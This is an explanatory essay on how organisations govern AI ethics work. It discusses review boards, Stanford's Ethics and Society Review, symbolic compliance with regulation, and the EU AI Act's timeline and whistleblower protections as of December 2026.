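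Hardly any interviewees could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, and one interviewee suggested the absence of lawsuits as a measure. None of these shows whether the board improved a product. A board can record many approvals by approving everything, and a company may avoid lawsuits because the people it harms never find out. Boards could learn more by comparing what each team submitted with what it released, and asking which changes the team would have made anyway.

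Reviewers' jobs can be at risk because the harms a board prevents are never seen. One interviewee said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they seemed to perform badly on measures based on code or efficiency. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern AI. In their interviews, seven of the nine practitioners without a board thought one would be promising, but they didn't compare products from organisations with and without boards. Deng and colleagues add that such boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process.

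### Tying research money to a review

Stanford University required researchers to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive grants from a large AI programme at the university. Universities already have committees that protect people who take part in research, but these committees usually don't consider how the results might affect society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the review's first year.

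Researchers submitted a short statement with their grant proposal. In it, they described the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explained how the design would reduce them. In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers started requiring them to say what they would do about it.

The programme chose the proposals it wanted to fund on their scientific merit. At least two members of a review panel then read each proposal and rated their concern about it from one to five. The panel's members came from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. All the researchers received comments, and some had to reply before the review could end. The panel could recommend against funding, but the programme made the final decision.

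The panel could therefore require a reply and delay funding until it received one. It reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, asked for a reply on 16 and eventually supported all 41. The panel may have helped every project deal with its risks, or it may have been too lenient.

There are examples of both. One team was developing AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, which constrains the product. Another team was working on a noninvasive way to detect stress at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to address this risk. The team's reply covered data protection but not what might happen once a company sold the technology, and the panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in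 every paper about the project.

In a survey covering 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't respond, the true share would be closer to 40 percent. The researchers also interviewed 16 grant recipients, four of whom could name something specific they had changed. One team was rethinking its main research question to focus on privacy. Another recipient said the panel's points about data collection came too late, because the team had already collected its data.

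Among respondents whose projects had to reply to the panel, 67 percent said the process had influenced the design, which isn't much higher than the overall figure. Many of the others, who had only written a statement and read the comments, said the same. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "We don't want to be embarrassed".

These are participants' own accounts, and the study had no comparison group. A few participants had applied to the programme partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it. The review has continued, and by its fifth year it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI.

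A company could also hold the review early and require teams to respond, but it would need another way to enforce this than withholding funding, because a product team usually has its budget already. Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying the review to permission to hire staff or interns. Reviewers would also face more resistance from product teams than from researchers, because a month's delay annoys a researcher waiting for a grant but may lose a product team customers to a rival.

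### What a team needs besides a method

*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* describes a concern that reached a company's top managers. Francine, who worked on user experience at a company that sold software to other organisations, learned that a client that had asked for help with its software was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague wrote a letter saying that the work violated their values. Her manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive in effect told them to do their jobs, and said that refusing this client would "open a can of worms". The company hired an outside contractor to do the work.

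A better worksheet wouldn't have helped Francine, who had already noticed the problem, explained it and raised it with the right people. The executive's worry was understandable, since a company can't easily let every employee choose its customers. But the company apparently had no process for distinguishing a serious objection from a personal preference, and it excused Francine from the work without dealing with the harm.

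The paper argues that researchers should help build the support around a method. Teams need a process for contesting decisions, colleagues who will support them, and outside standards or laws they can point to. They also need performance reviews that recognise ethics work where that is useful, although people who disagree with their managers may be safer if their work attracts less attention.

Practitioners can sometimes attach ethical questions to a process that already has authority. In earlier research by Deng and colleagues, practitioners used their companies' privacy assessments to raise fairness. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees also favoured this approach. Ten of them credited success to integration with existing procedures, more than named any other factor. At the shop, the designer might find it easier to add a question about default settings to the privacy review than to persuade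 the company to create an ethics board.

### Why practitioners welcome regulation

A legal duty can change how a manager sees ethics work. When an analyst at a lender asks for two engineers to test a loan model because fairness matters, her request competes with new features. But if she says the company can't legally offer loans without the tests, her manager has to find the engineers or give up the product.

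Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite regulation to win support for responsible AI work, and that even a law that hasn't taken effect can help them. The prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies, create jobs and set aside money for responsible AI. The argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, because staff in those departments are responsible for considering it.

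A law also binds rivals, so the shop's manager would no longer have to wait for them to go first. But a manager who pays for fairness tests because the law requires them may refuse to pay for anything beyond that, and may lose interest if legislators postpone the requirement.

### Symbolic compliance

Companies can also respond to a rule with symbolic compliance, adopting the structures it asks for without making the change it was meant to bring about. Lauren Edelman studied this in American employers' responses to laws against discrimination, and Ari Waldman later observed a similar pattern in privacy. As Deng and colleagues summarise this research, when a law is ambiguous about what companies must do, they respond by creating offices, policies and procedures. Courts then treat these as evidence that a company took care, even if its underlying practices haven't changed.

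Suppose a law requires lenders to take "reasonable steps" against unfair lending. A lender appoints a fairness officer, trains its staff and has every team fill in a form. When a rejected applicant sues, the lender shows the court its forms. If the judge accepts them as proof of reasonable steps, the lender has little legal reason to change its lending model, and other lenders will copy the forms.

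Deng and colleagues suggest that something similar may already be happening with AI. In studies of regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff who knew how to do it. This fits the theory, but the companies may instead have been sincere and short of experts.

The reviewers recommend rules that make companies justify their trade-offs, record why they chose a safeguard and show what they did about the risks they found. They prefer this to long reports and rigid templates. Such rules would at least make the lender explain why it still rejects self-employed applicants. The reviewers also want rules to match the stages of actual development work and to encourage companies to train and employ the people needed.

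A company could still write a fluent justification for a decision it had already made, so a regulator would need to check the product as well as the documents. For instance, it could send the lender test applications that differ only in how the applicant earns a living. Rules about the product are the hardest to satisfy symbolically, because anyone can open a checkout page and see whether the box is ticked. But lawmakers can't write a rule like that for every harm, and precise rules may quickly become outdated, so some procedural duties seem unavoidable for products like the loan model.

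### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act combines bans with procedural duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation or deception by AI and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect this month. A developer whose manager asks for software that reads employees' emotions at work can now reply that this is illegal, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

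The lender's most important duties have not yet taken effect. The Act classes credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk uses, which will have to meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028.

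The EU postponed both sets of rules in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Such standards give teams something concrete to work from, but a lender could have excellent quality management and still choose a poor measure of fairness.

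The amendment may make it easier to test for discrimination, which teams have often struggled to do because they couldn't use data on characteristics such as ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias.

The long delay didn't cover the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The lender's chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

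Ordinary deceptive designs, such as misleading buttons, can work without AI, so they usually fall under other laws. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a European shop that relies on consent for its newsletter can't use one. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In the United States, the FTC's case against Amazon relied partly on a law that requires online subscription sellers to state their terms clearly, get consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

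Legal protection for employees who report risks is narrower than many practitioners might expect. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

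SB 53 wouldn't help the shop's designer or the lender's analyst, because their employers don't build the models it covers. It also doesn't protect someone who posts a warning on social media, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning from Anthropic.

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers many more jobs but applies only to reports about breaches of particular EU laws, including those on consumer protection and personal data. The AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. A designer who reports an illegal consent box could therefore be protected, even though nobody's life is at risk. An analyst who reports that the loan model lacks the safeguards the Act requires for high-risk systems would have a weaker case before December 2027, because the lender has no duty under the Act to provide them until then.
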